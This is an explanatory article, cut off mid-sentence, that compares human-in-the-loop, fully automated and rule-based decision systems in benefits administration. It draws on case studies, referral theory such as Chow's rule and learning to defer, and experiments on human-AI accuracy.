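# Human-in-the-loop AI compared with fully automated and rule-based systems: flexibility, interpretability and accountability

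## The three kinds of system and the claims made about them

Human-in-the-loop AI is any arrangement in which a person and a computer model both take part in deciding individual cases while the system is in use: whether an agency pays a benefit, whether a bank makes a loan, whether a patient needs a second scan. It has two main rivals. A rule-based system decides by conditions that people wrote in advance, such as an earnings threshold or a points formula with fixed weights. A fully automated system relies on a trained model, meaning a program that has extracted patterns from past cases, and the model's output takes effect with no person deciding the individual case. (Rule-based systems often run without a person too. The difference lies in where the rule came from.)

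Developers, officials and advocates commonly say that a person in the loop makes a system more adaptable, more reliable, easier to understand and easier to hold to account. Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others.

### One claim decided three ways

Unemployment insurance in the United States is a good example because its cases look simple but often aren't. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A worker files a claim, and the state agency checks whether she earned enough over the relevant period and lost her job through no fault of her own. The employer can dispute her account. If their accounts differ, an adjudicator questions both sides, which can take weeks, and either side can appeal. Assessing eligibility involves about 3,600 separate requirements.

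An office might have 10,000 benefit claims, including one from a care-home worker who ticked "quit" on the form. In the comments box, she wrote that two people had been covering a ward meant for five. Her employer says she left for no reason. The law allows benefits for people who quit for certain reasons, and hers may be one of them.

Under written rules, the program's inputs are the boxes on the form. It finds, in order, that the claimant's earnings were above the threshold, that the claimant quit, and that no listed good cause was selected, so it denies the claim. It ignores the comment because nobody wrote a condition for it. The record is excellent, however, because it shows which condition failed, and anyone can work out that a different tick would have changed the result. *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Frota, 2026) points out that Portugal offers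 claimants this kind of clarity in advance, through online calculators that use the same legal formula as the administration. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) lists the familiar weaknesses: mistakes in turning law into code, bad input data that a clerk might have spotted, and the loss of anyone's ability to judge the particular case.

A trained model working alone learns from past claims and their outcomes. Training adjusts its internal weights until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. It might give the care worker's claim a score of 0.31, an estimate of the chance that an adjudicator would have granted it. The office has set the threshold at 0.5, so the system sends a denial. Her comment may have affected the score if the model's inputs include free text and past claimants who wrote about short staffing tended to win. That's hard to know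 because, as Frota puts it, the logic exists only as learned weights. The record holds the inputs, the score and the model version, but nothing that corresponds to "condition three failed".

The example of a model working with caseworkers can borrow from a real design. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool with Colorado's unemployment agency and tested it on historical claims in a closed environment. One language model reads both sides' accounts and lists topics worth following up. The adjudicator picks from the list and can add instructions, a second model drafts questions, and the adjudicator edits, deletes or adds to them. In the care worker's case, a topic might be staffing on the ward, and a question might be whether she had complained before leaving. The adjudicator decides the claim after the answers arrive. Of the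 three kinds of system, this one can leave the fullest record, covering the topics offered and chosen, drafts, edits, answers and written reasons. It also takes an adjudicator's time on every claim.

Few offices run any of these systems in pure form. When Wisconsin's unemployment agency can't verify something in a claim, it places a "hold" on the account, which stops the claim until staff review it. By late November 2020 the pandemic had left a backlog of 98,915 holds. The agency had contractors train a model on 2.9 million earlier holds that staff had resolved by hand. Each week from January 2021, the agency ran all outstanding holds through the model, which predicted whether each could be lifted and gave a confidence score. Staff then chose a batch to lift and calculated a projected error rate for the whole batch, and managers approved it. Caseworkers handled the remaining holds. The agency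 also excluded one federal pandemic programme because it had too little history for the model to learn from, so in effect a fixed rule limited where the model was used.

By June 2021 the agency had lifted 169,257 holds this way and, by its own account, had denied nobody on the basis of the model's output. The Wisconsin Legislature's audit bureau was concerned that projected error rates had ranged from 5.5 to 26.8 percent, that the agency had set no error rate above which managers would refuse a batch, and that it could not show that it had reviewed each hold individually. People approved every batch, but as far as the auditors could establish, the decision to lift any individual hold was fully automated. Caseworkers decided the cases in which the hold remained.

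Other mixed systems combine written rules and people without a trained model. Ho and colleagues report that Connecticut used a rule-based bot to sort food-assistance renewals, and that workers did not have to check its work when it found nothing to review. Proxy means tests, which low- and middle-income countries often use to target aid, are a borderline case. Statisticians estimate the weights from past data, and the agency then applies them as a fixed formula. Frota puts these tests in a separate class, but they fit more naturally with rule-based systems because anyone who has the formula can redo the calculation.

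### What the person is able to change

"A caseworker was involved" can mean very different things. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of involvement and illustrates them with a driver and a route-planning program.

In *trivial monitoring*, the driver enters a start and a destination, and the program presents one route, which she can take or ignore. In *endpoint action*, the program presents several routes with labels such as "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and she picks one. In *involved interaction*, the driver enters that she wants to visit her sibling. The program asks when she is travelling, does some computing, then asks when she has to be there, what she needs to bring and whether anyone is coming along. Her earlier answers can determine the later questions. The result may be a route, or it may be a suggestion that a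 program given only two addresses could not have made, such as taking the train, going nearer the sibling's birthday, or staying at home because of the weather.

Behind the example is a definition from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute. Chiodo and colleagues model the program as an "oracle machine" *T*, which can pause, pass a question to an outside source and carry on with the answer. The outside source is the person, whom they represent as a function *f* from questions to answers. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers to it lead to different sets of possible results. An emergency stop does not count, since halting produces no result at all. The three degrees then follow:

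- Trivial monitoring has no real queries. *T* computes the same function whoever is watching.
- Endpoint action has exactly one, and the machine halts with the answer as its output (a "many-one reduction").
- Involved interaction has more than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance (a "Turing reduction").

Nothing in this assumes that the person is right, or even consistent from morning to afternoon.

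Under this definition, a program that asks a person twenty questions and ignores the answers is still trivial monitoring. The definition also gives some odd results. A fixed list of twenty yes/no questions is mathematically close to a single choice among 2^20 (1,048,576) options, though no driver could use a menu that long. Chiodo and colleagues concede that real systems are hard to classify, because showing that the answers matter requires an analysis of the whole computation.

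If the model recommends denying the care worker's claim, the caseworker can either release the letter or block it. The caseworker's role is trivial monitoring if blocking the letter leaves the claim undecided, but endpoint action if blocking it means the claimant gets paid, because the caseworker has then chosen between two results. The screen could look identical in both cases. Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, as Ho and colleagues describe it, is nominally endpoint action, because a Google tool analyses the hearing transcript and recommends a decision, which a human referee then reviews. Officials reported that the time per determination fell from several hours to five minutes. A former deputy director at the US Department of Labor worried about how meaningful review is when staff have a backlog to clear and only have to check a box. The Colorado tool comes closest to involved interaction,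 since the adjudicator's choices shape the questions, which in turn shape the evidence.

These degrees correspond only roughly to the more familiar terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, which describe whether a person has to act but not what the action can change. "Out of the loop" means that the machine never requests human input and nobody can intervene. "On the loop" usually means that a supervisor may intervene but doesn't have to, and Chiodo and colleagues place trivial monitoring there. Strictly, "in the loop" would then mean endpoint action or involved interaction, but everyday usage is looser. An office will say that its caseworkers are in the loop because no letter goes out until one of them clicks, even if the click can only release or stop the letter.

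Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, instead classify systems by who holds control. They reserve "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI decides and people correct or advise it. When a physician prescribes steroids for a knee injury, software points out that the patient is diabetic, and the physician then makes the final decision, they call that "AI-in-the-loop". By their definition, the Colorado tool isn't human-in-the-loop. The broader usage, which covers both kinds, suits a comparison with systems that have no person in them. But their distinction still matters for evaluation, because when a person makes the decision, the model's accuracy alone is a poor measure of the system.

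### Labelling data is a different job

The phrase "human-in-the-loop" also covers people who never see a live case. Lasky's (2025) encyclopedia entry, *Human-in-the-loop (HITL)*, lists three jobs for the human: labelling the data the model learns from, tuning the model by scoring data, and checking its outputs. In active learning, which happens before the care worker files her claim, the program selects the examples it is least certain about and sends them to a person to label, so that the model improves with fewer examples.

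Wisconsin shows how easily labelling training data can be confused with deciding cases. The model there learned from adjudicators' past decisions to predict whether a hold could be lifted, although a state official said, according to Ho and colleagues, that the "AI taught itself all of the eligibility rules". Those adjudicators had in effect labelled 2.9 million examples, but they had no say over a hold that the agency lifted in bulk the following January. A model can have thousands of labellers and still be fully automated, so the comparison between the three kinds of system has to concern people who decide cases. Chiodo and colleagues also exclude human input during training from their analysis.

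### The case for the person, and the complaint about the phrase

People argue for putting a caseworker in the loop because nobody can write rules, or collect past cases, for everything that will happen. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that people bring in context that the system either does not have or cannot interpret. For example, the adjudicator on the care worker's claim might know that inspectors had visited the same home a month earlier. Facts that the person has and the system has not been given are called private information, and they are probably the best reason to expect a person to add something to a good model.

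People can also take over when the machine's confidence is low. In Lasky's example, a cash machine that can't read the amount on a cheque prompts the customer to type it in and flags the cheque for a bank employee. Developers then need only an algorithm that can get as far as the next handover, rather than a perfect one, though how many cases to hand over, and which, can partly be calculated. Lasky adds that the combination of person and machine is frequently more powerful than a fully automated or fully manual system.

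Human participation doesn't guarantee transparency, since a caseworker can click past a score that means nothing to her. The encyclopedia entry is therefore wrong to infer that designers must make the model understandable because people take part. Chiodo and colleagues argue more convincingly that to put a question to a person, the program has to express some intermediate step in terms that a person can read. Each real query then exposes one point inside the black box, and a long exchange replaces one large black box with many small ones. This is a strong reason to think involved interaction improves transparency, but it doesn't apply to trivial monitoring.

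When an official makes a decision, there is also somebody who can answer for it. According to a profile in AI Magazine (2026), Missouri's benefits department follows a "strict" human-in-the-loop philosophy in which only caseworkers decide eligibility. The profile credits this arrangement with keeping the department within federal rules and guarding against algorithmic bias. This is typical of how agencies present the idea, but it is not evidence that the caseworkers do guard against bias.

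*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" is itself harmful. The title is modelled on "greenwashing", because the phrase presents a system in the best light without disclosing what the human does. A typical definition requires human input "at some level", which rules out almost nothing. The paper also objects to the metaphor. In robotics there is a real loop, because signals travel from the sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to the motors. A benefits decision draws on information from many places and doesn't routinely feed back to them. In ordinary use, keeping someone "in the loop" means keeping them informed, normally without expecting them to do anything, so the phrase can suggest that a person has control when they are only being informed.

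The point about geometry is weaker than the complaint about vagueness. The exchange between a Colorado adjudicator and the drafting model is close enough to a loop for most purposes, and a better name would not give any caseworker more power. The vagueness is a more serious problem. Frota observes that a caseworker can be technically in the loop but lack the authority, time, information or incentives to challenge the model, and the label would still apply. Some legal protections apply only to decisions made without a person, which gives organisations a motive to say that a person was involved.

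The evidence is also weaker than the confident statements suggest. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban write that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, and cite a 2022 article by Ben Green on the flaws of oversight policies. Wilson and colleagues cite the same article for the view that there is no empirical evidence of improvement. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also acknowledge that there is little research on what oversight should look like in practice. Anyone who claims a benefit from people in the loop should therefore say which set-up they have in mind and what difference the person makes, though none of this shows that people in the loop fail. Wilson and colleagues similarly recommend asking of any such system whether the person is there for training or for decisions, what effect the person has, and who has measured it.

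### What would count as evidence

Reliability is the easiest of the claims to test, provided that the comparison has enough arms. Magesh and colleagues ran a randomised trial that compared follow-up questions from the model alone, from adjudicators using the model, and from unaided adjudicators. The combination shows *augmentation* if it does better than the person alone, and *synergy* if it does better than both the person alone and the model alone. Only synergy would support Lasky's claim that the combination is the most powerful option. An office that compares its caseworkers before and after they get a model can detect augmentation but not synergy, because it has no results for the model alone.

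*Flexibility* is how well decisions hold up in cases or circumstances the system was not built for, and how quickly people can change the system. Researchers can measure it by dividing the 10,000 claims into ordinary ones and unusual ones like the care worker's, and counting each system's errors in each group. They can then count again after a change in the law or the economy has made past data or old rules a poor guide, which is called distribution shift. The argument for caseworkers is stronger if they prevent more errors among the unusual claims than they add among the ordinary ones. It is weaker if they override the model as often on easy cases as on hard ones, or if their overrides are wrong as often as they are right.

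How quickly a system can change should be assessed separately from how well it handles unusual cases. Editing a written rule changes every later decision at once. A model may need retraining, which can be difficult. Wisconsin's agency told the auditors that retraining on recent holds would probably make its model less accurate, because the recent data included holds lifted on the basis of the model's own predictions. Caseworkers can be told about a new law in a morning, but an agency can't quickly add trained staff. Ho and colleagues report that early in the pandemic new unemployment claims ran at 11 to 33 times their previous volume, while official training for adjudicators typically takes six to eight weeks and becoming competent takes far longer. The share of first payments made within three weeks fell from about 90 percent to nearly 50 percent. Staff who handle unusual claims well may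 still struggle with a flood of ordinary ones, so a study of one ability provides little evidence about the other.

*Interpretability* is how far a person can find out why a decision was made and predict what would change it. It can be tested by giving claimants or caseworkers the record of a decision, changing one fact, asking them what the system would now decide, and scoring their answers. Written rules should do well on this test if people can see them. Frota notes that Colombia kept parameters of its Sisbén welfare scoring system confidential, and people can't use a hidden formula to understand their scores. For a human-in-the-loop system, the claim of interpretability holds up if people predict better from its records than from those of the model alone. It fails if the caseworker's stated reasons don't help people predict decisions. An adjudicator who simply accepts a score of 0.31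 and then writes a paragraph about insufficient cause has not explained the actual decision, even if the paragraph is sincere.

*Accountability* is whether an identifiable party must explain a decision, can correct it and bears the consequences. It is assessed by tracing a sample of wrong decisions to find out whether each had a named person attached, whether that person could have decided otherwise, how long the correction took and who bore the loss. A human-in-the-loop system does well if the named person had real power over the result and wrong decisions are corrected sooner, and badly if that person could only release the letter. Accountability can also exist without a person in the loop. In Wisconsin, state law would classify an overpayment caused by a wrongly lifted hold as the department's error and forbid collecting it from the claimant, so the state bore the cost whether or not anyone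 had looked at the case.

Interpretability and accountability may also conflict. Chiodo and colleagues argue that a long exchange between person and program makes the reasoning easier to see but responsibility harder to assign, since nobody can easily tell which of a dozen answers caused the claim to fail. When a person gives only a single approval at the end, it is clear who approved the result but not how the program reached it. They call this trade-off unavoidable, though their argument is theoretical and not backed by measurements. A good log of who answered what might reduce the trade-off, although they doubt that even a complete log would be enough to determine how much each answer mattered.

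## What theory predicts about sending cases to a person

An office that keeps caseworkers in the loop must choose which claims they see. If they decide every claim, the model saves little time. If they see a random selection, they spend most of the day on claims the model would have got right. The obvious plan is for the model to decide the easy claims and refer the doubtful ones to a person, which computer scientists call deferral or rejection. Mathematical theory makes definite predictions about when referral is worthwhile, and some of them are unfavourable to the person.

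### How each system represents doubt

Written rules can't represent doubt, except through the exceptions their writers thought of. The program that denied the care worker's claim because she ticked "quit" would also have denied the claim of someone who quit out of boredom. An office could add a rule that sends every claim with a comment to a caseworker. That rule would have caught her claim, but it would also send caseworkers claims with irrelevant comments, such as "thank you".

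A trained model produces a score, and its score of 0.31 for the care worker's claim amounts to a confidence of 0.69 in a denial. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 69 percent of the denials it makes at 0.69 confidence are correct. Models can be badly miscalibrated, and a model that is calibrated on last year's claims may not be calibrated on this year's.

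Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for a model to decline a case. One is ambiguity, when similar past cases ended differently, perhaps because the form had no field for the deciding fact. More data of the same kind won't help. The other is novelty, when the case is unlike anything in the training data. A model's probability is a reasonable guide to ambiguity but a poor one to novelty, because the model can give such a case a very high score.

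A probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A model might report 0.7 whether adjudicators granted 7 of 10 similar claims or 7,000 of 10,000. A standard 99 percent confidence interval runs from 32 to 92 percent in the first case and from 69 to 71 percent in the second. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for donated kidneys in the United States that takes this difference into account. The system learned readable rules from past offers, estimated the chance that a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers, and used a rule only if its whole interval lay on one side of a cut-off. These rules decided 93.5 percent of 21,574 test kidneys. Rules can therefore include a measure of doubt if somebody counts the cases behind them, although rules learned this way are a trained model in readable form.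 A second, less readable model decided the other 6.5 percent in place of human reviewers, so the study didn't test how well people would have handled them.

People's stated confidence in their judgements can be far off. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 online participants to judge statements drawn from Wikipedia, with an AI's probability on the screen. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 percent were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16 percent were false. The participants were members of the public, not adjudicators working in their own field. An adjudicator can also usually name what she is unsure about and ask somebody, and a score of 0.69 does not help her do that.

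### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived the best possible rule for a machine that may decline to answer in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). To extend the rule to allow for human mistakes, let *p* be the model's confidence in its own answer, *h* the reviewer's accuracy on such cases, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the cost of a wrong decision.

If the model decides, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If a person decides, the office pays *c* for the review and can expect to lose (1 − *h*)*L* through the reviewer's own errors. Referral is therefore cheaper when

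(1 − *p*)*L* > *c* + (1 − *h*)*L*,

which rearranges to

*p* < *h* − *c*/*L*.

Suppose reviewers are right on 82 percent of such claims, a review costs $10 and a wrong decision costs $200. The threshold is 0.82 − 0.05 = 0.77. The care worker's claim, at 0.69, goes to a person, because the expected cost is $62 for an automatic denial and $46 for a referral. These figures, and all those below about the office's 10,000 claims, are invented for illustration.

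Chow's original rule omits *h* and assigns a fixed penalty to declining, which amounts to assuming a perfect reviewer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The machine should then answer when its confidence is above 0.8 and decline otherwise. Confidences of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the probabilities needn't be exact as long as they fall on the correct side of the threshold.

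A model's probabilities are often inaccurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. If the model is right on only 70 percent of the claims it scores at 0.85, the office will automate claims that it should refer to a person.

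Separate thresholds also make sense when some mistakes are worse than others. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. In its main scenario, a missed warm day counts as a loss of 100 units, a false alarm as 3 and a review as 1. With a perfect reviewer, the system should refer a prediction of "safe" when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 percent, but a prediction of "too warm" only when that chance exceeds 33 percent. A benefits office that considers a wrongful denial worse than an overpayment would likewise refer denials more readily than approvals.

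An agency may be unable to put a price on an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative in which the agency sets a maximum error rate for automated decisions and automates as many cases as it can within that limit. Wisconsin's agency, which had no such limit, could have used something like this. But the method doesn't account for how well people decide the remaining cases, so an agency can meet its limit even if its reviewers do worse on those cases than the model would have done.

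### Ten thousand claims

Suppose the written rules get 8,500 of the 10,000 claims right and the model gets 9,200 right. The model is right on 7,760 (97 percent) of the 8,000 claims where its confidence is above the threshold, and on 1,440 (72 percent) of the 2,000 uncertain claims.

If the office refers the 2,000 uncertain claims to reviewers who are 82 percent right on them, they get 1,640 right and the total rises to 9,400. But reviewers who see the model's answer may copy it. If they do so on half the claims, and those are as hard as the other half, they get 720 of the copied claims right and 820 of the rest, for a total of 9,300. If reviewers decide every claim themselves but are only 65 percent right, they get 1,300 right and the total falls to 9,060.

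| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 8,500 | $300,000 |
| Model alone | 9,200 | $160,000 |
| Referral, reviewers 82% right | 9,400 | $140,000 |
| Referral, same reviewers copying the model on half | 9,300 | $160,000 |
| Referral, reviewers 65% right | 9,060 | $208,000 |

In the fourth row, the reviewers who copy half the time still add 100 correct decisions, so a study that measured only accuracy would report a benefit. But the reviews cost $20,000 and prevent $20,000 worth of errors, so the office would have done just as well without the reviews.

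Yu and colleagues prove that referral raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model *on the referred cases*. The reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't matter. In the last row, the reviewer must be right more than 72 percent of the time on those cases, or more than 77 percent if the gain is to justify the reviews. The threshold was higher in the river study, where the model was right on 93 percent of the referred days. Missed warm days counted as such serious errors that the system referred many days on which the model was probably right. A simulated reviewer who was right 90 percent of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7 to 91.3 percent, while one who was right 95 percent of the time raised it to 93.6 percent.

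By the same reasoning, when reviewers are scarce, the office should rank claims by how much a review is expected to save and work down the list until the time or the savings run out. Each extra review is expected to save no more than the one before, so doubling the number of reviewers less than doubles the benefit unless the expected savings are the same for every claim reviewed.

### Training the model to refer

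Chow's rule with a single *h* assumes that reviewers are equally good at every kind of case. Real adjudicators might be excellent on disputes about working conditions and poor at reconstructing earnings from five part-time jobs. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that use past human decisions to estimate where people do better. In Mozannar and Sontag's version (*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, 2020), the best policy is to refer a case when the model's highest probability for any answer is no greater than the probability that the expert is right, given the information available to the model. This is the same comparison as in Chow's rule, except that reviews are free and *h* is estimated separately for each case.

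To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add a "refer" output to the model's ordinary answer outputs. On each training example, the model scores better for putting weight on the correct answer, and also for putting weight on "refer" if the human expert got that example right. The developers can give less weight to learning the answers to examples the expert already handles, to focus training on the others.

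Training a model together with the referral decision matters most when the model is simple or data is scarce. If adjudicators always decide one of two groups of claims correctly, a simple model that tries to fit both groups may fit neither, whereas a jointly trained model can leave that group to the adjudicators and learn the other properly. In 200 simulated trials of roughly this situation, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training a model first and comparing confidences afterwards. On an image-recognition task with only 2,000 training examples, it reached 70.1 percent accuracy against 62.3 percent. But when Mozannar and Sontag tried both methods on about 25,000 tweets, using a simulated expert, the results hardly differed (92.9 against 92.4 percent).

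The method can also take advantage of private information that adjudicators have. The model never learns that inspectors had visited the care home, but it can learn that adjudicators do unusually well on care-home claims and refer those claims to them. To learn this, it needs records of both the adjudicator's decision and the right answer, and benefits offices rarely have the right answer. If the file just treats the adjudicator's decision as the right answer, as it did for the holds on which Wisconsin trained its model, the adjudicator will appear to be right every time, and the system will learn to refer far too many claims. Appeals provide a partial check, but only for people who appeal.

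A more elaborate method does not necessarily do better. On the river data, Yu and colleagues found that an estimator with six different signals of uncertainty ranked the model's errors slightly better than plain confidence did, yet it led to a higher cost of 0.567 a day, against 0.416 for Chow's rule. Two adapted learning-to-defer methods cost 1.048 and 1.310 a day, while reviewing every day would have cost 1. The test was somewhat unfair to these two methods because the researchers kept the underlying model fixed, which ruled out joint training. Still, an office with a well-calibrated model and a modest archive should probably try the simple threshold first.

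Referral can also make a system less fair than either the model or the person alone. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often innocent tweets were wrongly flagged as offensive when they were written in African-American English and when they were not. The rate was higher for African-American English by 0.226 with the model alone and by 0.03 with a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the system chose between the two by comparing their confidences, the gap grew to 0.449. An office that has tested its model and its caseworkers only separately therefore can't assume the combination is fair.

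### Combining two answers

An office might collect answers from both the model and the person and combine them, instead of having one or the other decide each case. The accuracy of any such combination can't exceed 1 minus the chance that both are wrong. When both are wrong on a yes/no decision, they give the same answer, so choosing between them can't produce the right one.

On the 2,000 uncertain claims, the model is wrong 28 percent of the time and the reviewers 18 percent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.28 × 0.18, or about 5 percent of claims, so choosing between their answers can give at most 95 percent accuracy. If the model also makes every error the reviewers make, both are wrong on 18 percent and the maximum is 82 percent, which the reviewers already reach on their own.

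An office should expect accuracy well below even the 95 percent ceiling. If their errors are independent, the model and the reviewer disagree on about 718 of the 2,000 claims, with the reviewer right on 459 and the model right on 259. Always following the reviewer still gives 1,640 correct decisions. Reaching the ceiling of about 1,900 would require somebody to know which of the two was right in each disagreement.

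Intermediate cases follow from a formula that Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, then

P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

If the correlation is 0.4, the ceiling for the uncertain claims is about 88 percent. Guo and colleagues also derive a level of correlation above which no combination based on confidence can help. That result is harder to use because it is an approximation for two equally accurate parties who are only slightly better than guessing. For accuracies of 72 and 82 percent, it gives a limit of about 1.75, even though a correlation can't exceed 1.

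The office can't safely follow whichever of the two, the person or the AI, is more confident, even if both are perfectly calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed method of turning the two probabilities into a yes/no decision will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one.

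A small invented example shows how this can happen with 125 claims:

- On 90 claims, the model and the caseworker are both 90 percent sure that the agency should pay, and it should.
- On 10 claims, the model is 90 percent sure that the agency should pay, while the caseworker leans 60 percent towards denial. Denial is right.
- On another 10, the positions are reversed, and denial is again right.
- On the last 15, both lean 60 percent towards denial, which is right for 5 of them.

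Suppose a person and an AI system judge the same 125 claims, and both are calibrated. Each is 90 percent sure on 100 claims and right on 90 of them, and 60 percent sure on the other 25 and right on 15. Each alone gets 105 right, or 84 percent, but following whichever is more confident gets only 95 right, or 76 percent. Their 90 percent probabilities are accurate on average but worthless on the claims where the other disagrees, and this can't be detected from either one's own record.

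Peng and colleagues identify one exception. If one party usually decides and the other steps in only when certain, the combination is never less accurate than the usual decider alone, because a calibrated party who is certain is always right. This is a reasonable theoretical argument for letting caseworkers override obvious mistakes. But it depends on people being certain only when they should be, and participants in the fact-checking experiment were wrong about 29 percent of the statements they called definitely false. Outside this exception, the office needs either independent errors or data on how the two parties' answers and errors are related.

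The model's and the caseworker's judgements are unlikely to be independent when both read the same form, and people don't necessarily allow for the overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses "correlation neglect", in which a person treats the AI's recommendation as separate evidence although both have drawn on the same facts. A caseworker who leans towards denial because of the ticked box, and then sees that the model also recommends denial, may feel much surer even though she has learned almost nothing new.

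These limits don't apply to a person who gets new evidence. If the adjudicator and the model both start with the wrong answer, the adjudicator may still reach the right one by telephoning the care worker and asking whether she complained about staffing. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude from their results exchanges that generate new answers. This is a theoretical reason to favour involved interaction over endpoint action.

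### Confident errors after the world changes

Suppose a large employer in the state closes several sites and, to avoid redundancy payments, pressures its staff to sign resignation letters. Their claims look like the thousands of ordinary resignations in the model's data, so it recommends denial with high confidence. Its accuracy on 1,000 of the 8,000 confident claims falls from 97 to 60 percent.

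The office loses 370 correct decisions, and the total under referral drops from 9,400 to 9,030. The model's confidence reflects how such claims turned out in the past, and nothing on the form has changed, so its confidence does not fall. Referral by confidence therefore sends none of the 1,000 claims to the caseworkers, who might recognise the employer's name. If the office knew that the model was right on only 60 percent of these claims, it would refer all of them, and reviewers who were right 82 percent of the time would recover 220 correct decisions.

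The river study includes a measured example of this. When Yu and colleagues applied their Columbia River model to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34 to 83 percent of days, but Chow's rule referred only 8 to 36 percent of days.

One remedy is to detect novelty directly. Yu and colleagues added a gate that measured how far each day's readings were from the training data and referred anything too distant to a person. At the new stations, it referred every day's readings. This is safe if there are enough accurate reviewers, but it leaves little for the automated system to do. The gate also can't detect familiar inputs whose right answer has changed, which matters more for benefits than for rivers. It would miss the forced resignations, as well as cases affected by a new law that made short staffing a good reason to quit.

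Random audits don't have this blind spot. Suppose the office sends a random 5 percent of confident claims to a person. That is 400 claims, which cost $4,000 to audit, and at the usual 3 percent error rate the auditors should find 12 errors. After the change, about 50 of the audited claims come from the affected group and contain 20 errors, while the other 350 contain 10 or 11, so the auditors find about 30. Chance alone would rarely push the count above 20, so the office has good reason to investigate. Because two-thirds of the errors involve one employer, it will probably find the cause.

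The calculation assumes that auditors can always tell errors from good decisions. If they were only 82 percent right, as reviewers are on the uncertain claims, they would wrongly object to dozens of good decisions. They would report about 80 errors before the change and 92 after it, and that difference could easily be chance. Audits therefore need more careful work than ordinary reviews, preferably by people who haven't seen the model's answer. Audits also take time to reveal a problem. If the 10,000 claims arrive evenly over ten weeks, the auditors go from finding about one error a week to finding three, and it may be a month before anyone is sure that something is wrong.

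### What theory leaves to measurement

The formulas treat *h* as a known number. Agarwal and colleagues measured it in their fact-checking experiment at every level of the AI's confidence. Participants beat the AI only when the AI's estimated probability that a statement was true lay between 0.33 and 0.69. Referring just those statements gave 74.9 percent accuracy, against 73.3 percent for full automation. They also estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the model in the experiment, the best policy would still refer some statements but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Chow's rule predicts this, since a better model leaves fewer cases below the threshold. An office that has found its reviewers worth their cost therefore has to check again after each upgrade.

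Reviewer accuracy can also depend on the referral policy itself. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that common referral methods refer a lopsided mix of cases. With chest X-rays, methods that referred a tenth of all images referred between 38 and 48 percent of those in the rare class. Pesenti and colleagues then had 226 people sort 150 referred galaxy images each, with different mixes for different groups. People who saw a very lopsided mix were less accurate on the common type. The researchers tentatively suggest that people expect a balance and start to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer. If nearly all the claims referred to an adjudicator deserve denial, she may begin granting some that she would otherwise have correctly denied.

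Other recent work acknowledges related gaps. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses reviewers whose reliability changes over time. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that the mix of cases stays the same, and lists missing human answers, changes in expert behaviour and limits on experts' availability as outside its analysis. Such problems are common in a benefits office with a backlog.

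An office could measure many of the theory's inputs with one modest experiment. Reviewers would decide one random sample of claims before seeing the model's answers and another after seeing them, and a more experienced adjudicator would then establish the right answers. The first sample would show how accurate the reviewers are on their own and how much their errors overlap with the model's. The difference between the samples would indicate how much reviewers copy the model and whether copying makes their decisions more or less accurate.

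## Laboratory experiments on accuracy and error-catching

Researchers have run hundreds of laboratory experiments of roughly this kind, though rarely with benefit claims. Participants judge cases with known answers, some with an AI's advice and some without, and the researchers compare the scores. On average, people do better with AI than without it. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, so an organisation that cared only about the measured score would generally have done better to use just the stronger one.

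### Two meta-analyses

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how they did together. Many tested several arrangements or used several measures, so the meta-analysis included 370 effects. Most of the AI tested was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) then did the same for generative AI, such as language models, and by October 2026 had 1,955 effects from 420 papers.

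These experiments measure percentages correct, minutes taken, marks for an essay and much else, so the researchers need a common unit. They use Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores among participants:

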